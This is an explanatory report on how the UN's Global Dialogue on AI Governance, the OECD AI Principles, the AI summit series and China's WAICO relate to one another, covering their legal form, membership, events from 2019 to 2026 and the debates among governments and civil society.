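# The United Nations, the OECD, the AI summits and China's World AI Cooperation Organization: how they relate

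## The UN, the OECD, the AI summits and WAICO: what each one is

International AI governance is the rules, standards and practices governments use to try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. No single organisation runs it. Four bodies or processes with overlapping tasks do much of the work: the United Nations (UN); the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023; and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative whose founding treaty was signed by 29 states in Shanghai in July 2026.

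The UN has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Secretary-General's office first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, and the body started work in October 2023, according to its final report, the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), known in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*. In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. The UN's output on AI therefore consists of resolutions,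 expert reports and the record of the Global Dialogue's debates.

The Paris-based OECD is a much smaller group of mostly rich market democracies, and new members need the consent of existing ones. Its staff have worked on AI since 2016. In May 2019 its Council, where member governments take decisions, adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles. Non-member states may also adhere to it. Since 2024 the OECD has run its AI work jointly with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which has a wider membership.

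The AI summits have no members. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The British government invited other governments to the first summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). A summit usually produces a declaration, which governments may choose to endorse. The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment separate from the UN Panel's work.

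WAICO is the newest of the four and the only organisation among them that deals solely with AI. China's government proposed it on 26 July 2025, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Any state may apply to join, and WAICO's Council approves applications. Eight more countries had joined the first 29 by the time SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, published its briefing *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Most of these 37 countries are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. By 9 November 2026 China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and described the organisation as still under construction, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). The legal form of WAICO's future output is undecided.

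### Which texts bind a state

A text binds a state if breaking it is a breach of international law. Whether a text is binding depends on what the governments intended when they agreed to it, however solemn its title.

A General Assembly resolution has legal effect inside the UN. It can set a budget or create a new body, as resolution 79/325 did. Resolutions addressed to member states, such as resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024 on AI and sustainable development, are only recommendations. A government that voted for that resolution and then ignored it would embarrass itself but break no law. The Security Council can bind states, but the UN's AI governance work runs through the General Assembly. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026), who does not cover military AI, concludes that none of the UN's current initiatives can lead to binding regulation, and finds no discussion at the UN of an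 AI treaty.

The OECD's two main instruments are Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding but carry a political commitment. The OECD expects adherents to do their best to implement a Recommendation, and this is the instrument its members chose for AI. Governments that fall short face little beyond comparison with their peers. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a policy brief from a Brazilian think tank, found that neither type of instrument carries sanctions and that their effect varies greatly from member to member. The OECD's 2024 review of the AI Recommendation was more positive, concluding that adherents were implementing it and that it had become a useful reference for national policy, but the OECD was assessing its own standard.

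Unlike the OECD, the AI summit series has no standing committee that could later ask a government what it did about a summit declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that went to EU delegations eight days before the New Delhi summit was due to open. It begins with the belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", which a government can agree with without taking on any obligation.

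Treaties do bind governments, usually in two steps. A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It takes on the full obligations only once it has ratified the treaty (the domestic approval by which a state agrees to be bound) and the treaty has entered into force.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI shows how long the gap can be. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union (EU), and its conventions are open to states outside Europe. It launched the negotiations in 2022, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank. The EU signed on 5 September 2024, but "subject to its conclusion at a later date", as the Council of the EU put it. The proposal to conclude it reached the EU's member governments only in June 2025, with the European Commission's *Annexes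 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The convention takes effect three months after it has five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*. Magliveras counted no ratifications in August 2026. Even in force, the convention would be mild. Parties would have to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is in use, but the text sets no particular sanctions and relies on governments to report on themselves, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

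Whether a text is legally binding can thus be a poor guide to its practical influence. In June 2019, the month after the OECD adopted its non-binding Recommendation, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, welcomed principles drawn from it. The European convention, a treaty, still had no ratifications almost two years after it opened for signature.

WAICO's founding agreement is also a treaty, but it creates an organisation. Its duties are those of membership, such as paying annual contributions, and it enters into force after three ratifications. China supplied the first on 6 November 2026, when its legislature voted to approve the agreement, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. The one-sentence decision, which appears in full in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), contains no reservation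 (a statement by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty). A "founding member" of WAICO is a state that has signed the agreement but may not yet be bound by it.

The functions Magliveras lists from WAICO's agreement are matching supply and demand among members, building skills, and coordinating strategies and technical standards. He says WAICO might one day adopt binding principles of its own, but that would need much more agreement among the members than these functions do.

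None of the four can inspect or penalise an AI developer. States could give an international body such powers, and they have done something similar for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under agreements with governments. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, proposes an AI organisation that would monitor compliance with safety standards. The proposed organisation is also named WAICO, but it is different from the one in the agreement that governments signed in Shanghai. For now, national authorities and the EU hold the power over companies, and the EU's AI Act applies directly in its member states.

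### Inside the UN, linked to it, or independent

Organisations that work on AI differ in how closely they are tied to the UN, and those ties determine who directs them and who may attend whose meetings.

A UN body is part of the UN itself. Member states create it through a UN organ, which can also change its mandate or close it. The UN Panel is such a body. The Global Dialogue is a recurring meeting, not a permanent office, but it belongs to the UN in the same way.

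Other organisations have their own treaty, members, budget and head. A relationship agreement ties each of them to the UN and sets out how the two share information, attend each other's meetings and divide work. These organisations include the UN's specialised agencies, such as UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture, and the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates the world's postal services.

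An independent intergovernmental organisation also rests on a treaty between states, but it is neither part of the UN nor one of its agencies. The OECD, which its members founded by a 1960 convention, is one such organisation, and WAICO is another. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization" in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's planned structure supports this description, since it is to have its own Council to take decisions and its own Secretariat to carry them out.

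WAICO is not a UN agency, though it has several links to the UN. Its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and they intend to support the UN's work on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and members' annual contributions will follow the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses. The promise to follow the Charter binds members to certain aims, but it gives the General Assembly no say over WAICO's budget or programme.

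The distinction affects how an organisation qualifies to attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists who could attend the first Dialogue, naming UN entities and specialised agencies separately from intergovernmental organisations "with observer status at the UN". Observer status lets an outside state or organisation attend a body's meetings, and usually speak, but not vote. A specialised agency qualifies by being one, whereas an independent organisation must first obtain observer status from the General Assembly to attend under the intergovernmental heading. WAICO's Council may also admit outside states and organisations as observers to its own meetings.

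*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, presents WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organisation to deal with the opportunities and challenges of AI. This is defensible if it means the first with its own treaty and AI as its only subject, but governments had already worked together on AI through the OECD, which adopted its Recommendation seven years earlier. SESEC more usefully describes WAICO as a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. The two have similar purposes, but only states can be members of WAICO, while GPAI is what the OECD calls a "multistakeholder initiative", in which experts from companies, universities and civil society take part alongside governments.

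### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

Most of these events fall within three years. The WAICO agreement was signed nine days after the first Global Dialogue closed. The dates for WAICO's progress between the proposal and the later signatures come from *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) and *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), official Chinese accounts republished by a Fudan University centre in Shanghai.

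- 22 May 2019: The OECD Council adopts the OECD AI Principles.
- June 2019: G20 leaders, meeting in Osaka, welcome principles drawn from the OECD text.
- 2020: Governments found GPAI.
- October 2023: The UN's advisory body on AI starts work.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park.
- 21 March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265 on AI and sustainable development.
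- 3 May 2024: The OECD revises its AI Principles, partly to cover generative AI.
- May 2024: The second AI summit meets in Seoul.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature in Vilnius.
- 22 September 2024: The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- February 2025: The third AI summit meets in Paris.
- 26 July 2025: China proposes a world AI cooperation organisation.
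- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly creates the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- 1 November 2025: President Xi Jinping promotes the Chinese proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea.
- February 2026: The fourth AI summit meets in New Delhi.
- 1 July 2026: The UN Panel releases its preliminary report.
- 6–7 July 2026: The Global Dialogue holds its first meeting, in Geneva.
- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine states sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
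- 17 July 2026: Xi announces the establishment of WAICO at the World AI Conference.
- 31 July 2026: Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam sign the WAICO agreement.
- 6 November 2026: China ratifies the WAICO agreement.

### The four side by side

| Body | Legal form | Members | Secretariat | Main AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Intergovernmental organisation under the UN Charter | 193 states | UN Secretariat, New York | General Assembly resolutions, UN Panel reports, the Global Dialogue |
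| OECD | Independent intergovernmental organisation under a 1960 convention | Mostly rich market democracies; other states may adhere to the AI Principles | OECD Secretariat, Paris | OECD AI Principles, policy data and analysis |
| AI summits | Series of meetings without a founding treaty | None; the host invites | None; the host government organises | Non-binding declarations, the International AI Safety Report |
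| WAICO | Independent intergovernmental organisation under a 2026 agreement | 38 founding members; open to all states | Shanghai, still being set up | No standards yet; plans centre on capacity building (help with skills, data and computing power) |

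## How the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance works

The Global Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and makes no decisions. Companies, researchers and civil-society groups take part alongside governments. The Dialogue's main distinction is that every UN member may attend. When the UN launched it in September 2025, 118 countries were not part of any of the prominent international initiatives on AI governance, according to the concept note for the launch, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (United Nations, 2025).

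### From the Global Digital Compact to the resolution

In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments accepted both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, but did not decide how the two bodies would work.

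Negotiations on that question, led by Spain and Costa Rica, began in New York in January 2025. Two changes between drafts shaped the result, one of which concerned military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reported that the third draft, of 24 June 2025, explicitly confined the resolution to non-military AI. The fourth draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), extended the limit to all activities of the UN Panel and the Dialogue, and negotiators kept that wording in the final text.

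The other change weakened the follow-up. Under the third draft, the President of the General Assembly would have appointed diplomats to lead consultations on a further resolution, on AI governance itself. Negotiators dropped that plan in July 2025, according to *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The final text instead provides for talks on "common understandings", a term with no defined legal form.

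The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States, which became the Dialogue's main opponent within a month, let it pass. The same morning, American diplomats demanded a vote on the UN's cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but had not given up its core priorities, including robust capacity building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the UN Panel's scientific independence and the role of non-governmental participants in the Dialogue. CSIS describes the outcome as a "minimum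 common denominator" that left disagreements about substance unresolved.

### What resolution 79/325 provides

The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long. The Dialogue meets every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. In 2026 that was the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The "AI Governance Dialogue" that the ITU held there in July 2025 was a different meeting, despite the similar name.

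Paragraph 4 gives the Dialogue seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparent and accountable AI systems under human oversight
- openly available software, data and AI models

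The aims for every subject on the list are for AI to contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets) and to help close digital divides between and within countries. The mandate therefore leans towards development, although safety is the first subject listed.

The military exclusion in the preamble keeps topics such as autonomous weapons off the Dialogue's agenda, but speakers can still raise them. Secretary-General Guterres did so when he opened the Geneva meeting, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing.

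The Dialogue has no budget of its own. The Secretary-General must support it "within existing resources", and the Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must publish. That money is partly intended to fund travel for people from developing countries, so their attendance depends partly on donors. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* welcomed the resolution's explicit mandates and timelines but called predictable funding a condition of credibility.

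The two Co-Chairs of each meeting write a summary, which governments neither negotiate nor adopt. For the second meeting, the resolution also requires the Co-Chairs to consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

### Whether the Dialogue coordinates other initiatives

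Several clauses concern work that is already under way elsewhere.

| Paragraph | Existing work concerned | What the clause provides |
|---|---|---|
| 4, opening | International cooperation in general | The Dialogue discusses it and shares best practices and lessons |
| 4(b) | UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms for capacity building | The Dialogue discusses how to use them to close gaps |
| 4(d) | Differing approaches to AI governance | The Dialogue discusses their interoperability and compatibility |
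| 5 and 6 | UN conferences, including AI for Good | The Dialogue meets alongside them |
| 8 | The review of the Global Digital Compact | The Co-Chairs supply common understandings as an input |
| 9 | UN agencies, funds, programmes and related organisations | The Assembly encourages them to take the Dialogue's contributions into consideration in capacity building |
| 10 | The UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | The Secretary-General draws on it to support the Dialogue |

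The Dialogue's task is therefore to discuss other initiatives, and it has no mandate to coordinate them. The words "coordinate" and "complement" do not appear in the resolution, which also does not name the OECD, GPAI, the G7 or the AI summits. Paragraph 9 comes closest to giving direction, but it only encourages action and applies only to the UN system.

UN officials have since described a larger role. At the launch, Guterres said the Dialogue would "complement existing efforts around the world" and mentioned the OECD and the G7. The first Co-Chairs wrote in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* that it could "help connect those efforts" and promote coherence among them, "where feasible". This is the organisers' interpretation of the mandate, and later Co-Chairs could read it more narrowly.

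Others wanted the Dialogue to make AI governance more coherent but disagreed about what it should build on. In its submission, the OECD (2026) asked the Dialogue to amplify existing work and avoid duplication, and offered its own definitions of an AI system and an AI incident as common ground. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) instead proposed a new global roadmap anchored in the UN. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) also asked for coordination across AI processes, but stressed close integration with existing UN work, including that of the UN human rights office. The EU wanted the Dialogue to recognise existing efforts and keep international rules from splitting into competing systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. The resolution does not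 specify whose framework the others should fit into.

### Preparing the first meeting

The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue. One must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. The Co-Chairs for 2026 were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors to the UN from El Salvador and Estonia. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and write the summary, which gives them unusual influence over a meeting that negotiates no text.

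López and Tammsaar published their draft note on 1 April 2026 and took written comments until the end of the month. Six months of consultations brought in more than 1,500 submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). The official form let each respondent choose up to four of the seven subjects as priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This shows a real difference between the governments and the other participants who replied, but the respondents were self-selected, so the ranking does not measure world opinion.

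The Co-Chairs sorted the seven subjects into four themes:

- **AI opportunities and implications**, covering its social, economic and cultural effects.
- **Bridging AI divides**, covering capacity building, access and open-source AI.
- **Safe, secure and trustworthy AI**, which also took in the compatibility of governance approaches.
- **Human rights**, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

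A joint secretariat organised the meeting. It brought together Guterres's own office, the UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO.

### The two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations sent representatives, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. By the UN's count, at least 30 of its members sent no delegation. Even so, far more countries attended than belong to any other AI governance initiative.

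The UN Panel presented its preliminary report on the first day. Ministers then read prepared statements, and smaller sessions took up the four themes. The organisers set aside time on the second day for people from other governance initiatives. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of that day's plenary, records a moderator asking how the Dialogue can strengthen cooperation without causing more fragmentation. A panellist pointed to the internet, where important forms of governance developed outside the UN and the UN found ways to work with them.

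The UN has coordination problems of its own. A UNESCO official told the plenary that 66 UN entities were running 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one entity.

Many governments tied the Dialogue to work they already supported. Germany's digital minister named the OECD AI Principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the ITU's AI for Good platform as the Dialogue's foundations. India's representative cited principles from the New Delhi summit. Thailand warned that fragmented governance would undermine trust and offered to host tests of common approaches. Indonesia asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" and for "capacity before compliance", meaning that poorer countries should get help before they face demanding rules.

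Some speakers wanted more than discussion. Pakistan's minister said countries just starting to build AI should help write the norms and standards. India's minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", which goes well beyond the resolution. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, on a study for a global AI treaty initiative. This qualifies Magliveras's finding that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty, though this work is still far from a negotiation.

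Participants at a Brookings event two weeks later had mixed views of the meeting, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found its discussions abstract and the way forward unclear.

### What the Co-Chairs concluded

The Co-Chairs' Summary identifies four "areas of emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

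1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular need protection from harm.
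4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

The fourth area contains the Dialogue's most direct conclusion about other initiatives, a call for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives". The four areas name no organisation except the UN. They do not mention the OECD, the AI summits or WAICO (which did not yet exist when the meeting took place). The Co-Chairs also do not assign work to anyone in these passages, so an OECD official and a Chinese diplomat could each endorse the fourth area without changing any plans.

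The points are also very general. They record what two ambassadors heard, and a government that disagrees with them has nothing to withdraw from.

### The United States' objections and the replies

American opposition is recent. The United States endorsed the OECD AI Principles in 2019, helped found GPAI in 2020 and led the General Assembly's first AI resolution, 78/265, in 2024. But the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

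On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States then stayed away from the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States had requested a recorded vote and objected strongly to the Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The remaining 72 members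 did not vote.

Later that month, Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) sets out the government's alternative, "real AI sovereignty", in which allies build up their own AI with American technology.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described the US administration as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration had not yet decided how to do this.

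The United States sent a working-level delegation to Geneva. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, promoted the adoption of AI and voluntary cooperation between governments and companies. She hoped that sharing American technology would lead to "bilateral diplomacy". The transcript of her speech breaks off mid-sentence, but she does not attack the Dialogue in the part it includes.

The resolution gives the Dialogue no control over anyone, so the American objection to "centralised control" does not describe the Dialogue itself. The objection makes more sense as a prediction, since an earlier draft foresaw a resolution on AI governance and Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by calling for a global governance system. The American complaint about Chinese influence is harder to reconcile with staying away. CSIS argues that the American withdrawal leaves a gap in leadership that China appears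 ready to fill.

UN officials and supporting states have answered mainly with arguments about inclusion. Guterres said the Panel's science would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter", according to the United Nations. At the Security Council, China warned against letting AI governance become a game for a club of wealthy nations. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, welcomed the Dialogue but said its success would depend on whether it stayed inclusive, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

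Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), written after the Geneva meeting, observed that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China. CSIS concluded in 2025 that American rejection of the Dialogue substantially reduced its near-term relevance. The strong attendance in Geneva shows that the Dialogue can meet without American backing, but not that it can change how the leading AI developers behave.

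Many governments see no need to choose between the UN Dialogue and US-led groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of states that works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. El Salvador and the EU joined it in late June 2026. Less than two weeks later, El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Geneva meeting, where the EU spoke in support of the Dialogue.

### Civil-society criticism

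Civil-society groups had pressed for a proper role well before the meeting. In a letter to the Co-Chairs, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called the April draft note a good baseline and made recommendations on procedure. The Co-Chairs promised that participation would be inclusive and that people could also contribute online and in writing, according to *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

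Five civil-society coalitions then wrote a joint report on the meeting. They praised the Co-Chairs' "careful stewardship" in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, but many of their requests point to obstacles to taking part. As CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises them, the coalitions asked for:

- help with visas for participants from the Global South
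- speaking slots for civil-society groups in the plenary
- confirmation of speakers at least two weeks ahead
- a way to contribute for people who cannot take the floor
- stronger links with other AI events, including the AI summits

They wanted the Summary to include "red lines", such as bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that uses lethal force. The last ban would be difficult to fit into a process that excludes military AI.

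The organisers have responded only in part. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session in Geneva, immediately after the Dialogue, at which the Co-Chairs spoke to civil-society groups, companies and researchers. Human rights and the protection of children are one of the Summary's four areas of convergence, but none of the proposed bans appears there. The next Co-Chairs are now responsible for the requests about visas and speaking slots.

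### The 2027 meeting and what follows it

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The UN Panel's next annual report will inform the discussion.

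Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, because they must also lead the consultations on common understandings. These will be the first talks within the Dialogue in which governments try to agree on something. The resolution does not specify how long the result should be, what it should cover or what happens if governments fail to agree. If the Co-Chairs seek consensus, as is usual at the UN, any participating government, including the United States, could hold out for weaker language.

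Whether the Dialogue will continue after May 2027 is undecided. Participants at the Brookings event understood that it had a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution provides for a meeting every year, but it names a venue only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves the General Assembly to decide during the review of the Global Digital Compact whether the meetings continue. Tanner and colleagues expect that review to coincide with the New York meeting, but the resolution places it in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments can therefore expect to have the common understandings before they decide whether to continue the Dialogue.

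In December 2025, in a document on the UN's long-running work on the information society, the General Assembly instructed the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN's capacity-building programmes, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. An ITU official presented the first results in Geneva. The Dialogue thus receives regular information about UN agencies' work, but has no similar arrangement with the OECD, the AI summits or WAICO.

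## What the OECD does on AI and how it works with the UN

The OECD wants the Global Dialogue to build on existing work, most of which is its own. It wrote the first AI principles that governments adopted together, and its definition of an AI system now appears in EU law with few changes. It also runs the secretariat of GPAI, a partnership of 46 countries and the EU, and publishes companies' reports on how they manage AI risks. The OECD's formal cooperation with the UN has produced much less.

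### How the OECD makes a standard

OECD standards begin in committee. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee, where member governments sit, agreed to set up an expert group on AI. Its more than 50 members, from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the OECD, the committee turned the group's conclusions into a draft standard and approved it in March 2019, and the Council adopted it in May, a year after the process began. Speed is one advantage of a small membership. UN negotiators later needed seven months just to agree on the procedures of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.

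Half of the OECD AI Principles apply to everyone who develops or operates AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, the rule of law and democratic values, which covers fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The other half consists of five recommendations to governments, which should invest in research, make data and computing power available, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for change and cooperate with each other.

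The 2024 revision made some of these broad aims more concrete. For example, if an AI system risks causing undue harm, people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely. The revision also added references to misinformation and environmental sustainability.

The OECD counts 47 adherents to the Principles, including the EU and non-member countries such as Egypt and Peru. Non-members that adhere make the same political commitment as members, but only members vote in the Council, which must adopt any change to the text. The committee must report within five years of a revision on how governments are applying the Principles, so the next report is due by 2029.

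An OECD text can spread when governments adhere to it, and also when lawmakers copy its wording into their own laws, whether or not they mention the OECD.

### How the OECD definition entered European law

The definition of an AI system is the clearest case. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". By 2023 chatbots and image generators were producing text and pictures, which do not fit easily under any of those three outputs. The phrase "human-defined" was also too narrow, because a system can pick up objectives from its training data that nobody wrote down.

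The OECD Council adopted a new definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act a month later, while the Council of Europe was still drafting its convention. The Act and the convention both used the new wording.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
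| How outputs arise | Not described | The system infers them from its input | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| What outputs can influence | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | Systems are designed with varying levels | Systems vary | Systems are designed with varying levels | Systems vary |
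| Adaptation after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary | A system may adapt | Systems vary |

The convention's explanatory report credits the OECD's revision. The EU and the OECD borrowed from each other. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, listed "content" as an output two years before the OECD did. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 already referred to "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical" environments. The OECD says it replaced "real" with "physical" partly to align with other international processes.

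In the OECD text, the wording only clarifies what a non-binding recommendation is about, while in the AI Act it determines which products fall under most of the law's rules, and companies that break those rules can face fines. The European Commission and the courts interpret the wording in the EU, and the OECD has no say in their decisions. A shared definition makes laws easier to compare, but two regulators could still read it differently. If the OECD revises its definition again, the AI Act will keep the old wording until EU lawmakers amend it.

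The OECD also lists the United States and the UN as users of its definition, without distinguishing between binding law and guidance.

### What China accepted in the G20

China is not an OECD member and does not adhere to the OECD's AI Principles, but it accepted much of their content through the G20. In June 2019, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers attached AI principles to their joint statement. The text of these principles came from the OECD Recommendation. The ministers supported the five principles for trustworthy AI but only took note of the five recommendations to governments. At the Osaka summit later that month, G20 leaders welcomed the "non-binding G20 AI Principles", and reaffirmed them in New Delhi in 2023.

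China has thus agreed, as a political matter, that AI should be transparent, safe and accountable. It has even accepted a principle that refers to human rights and democratic values, though governments interpret those terms very differently.

The G20 has no procedure for checking whether members apply the principles, and China does not answer to the OECD for how it applies them. China's support for the 2019 text did not amount to accepting the OECD's later revisions. The OECD writes in its history of its AI work that G20 leaders "endorsed" the principles, a slightly stronger word than the leaders used.

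The United States and China both accepted the G20 text, so diplomats can still start there when they need language that the two governments have already agreed on. However, the text is seven years old and does not mention generative AI.

### GPAI before and after it joined the OECD

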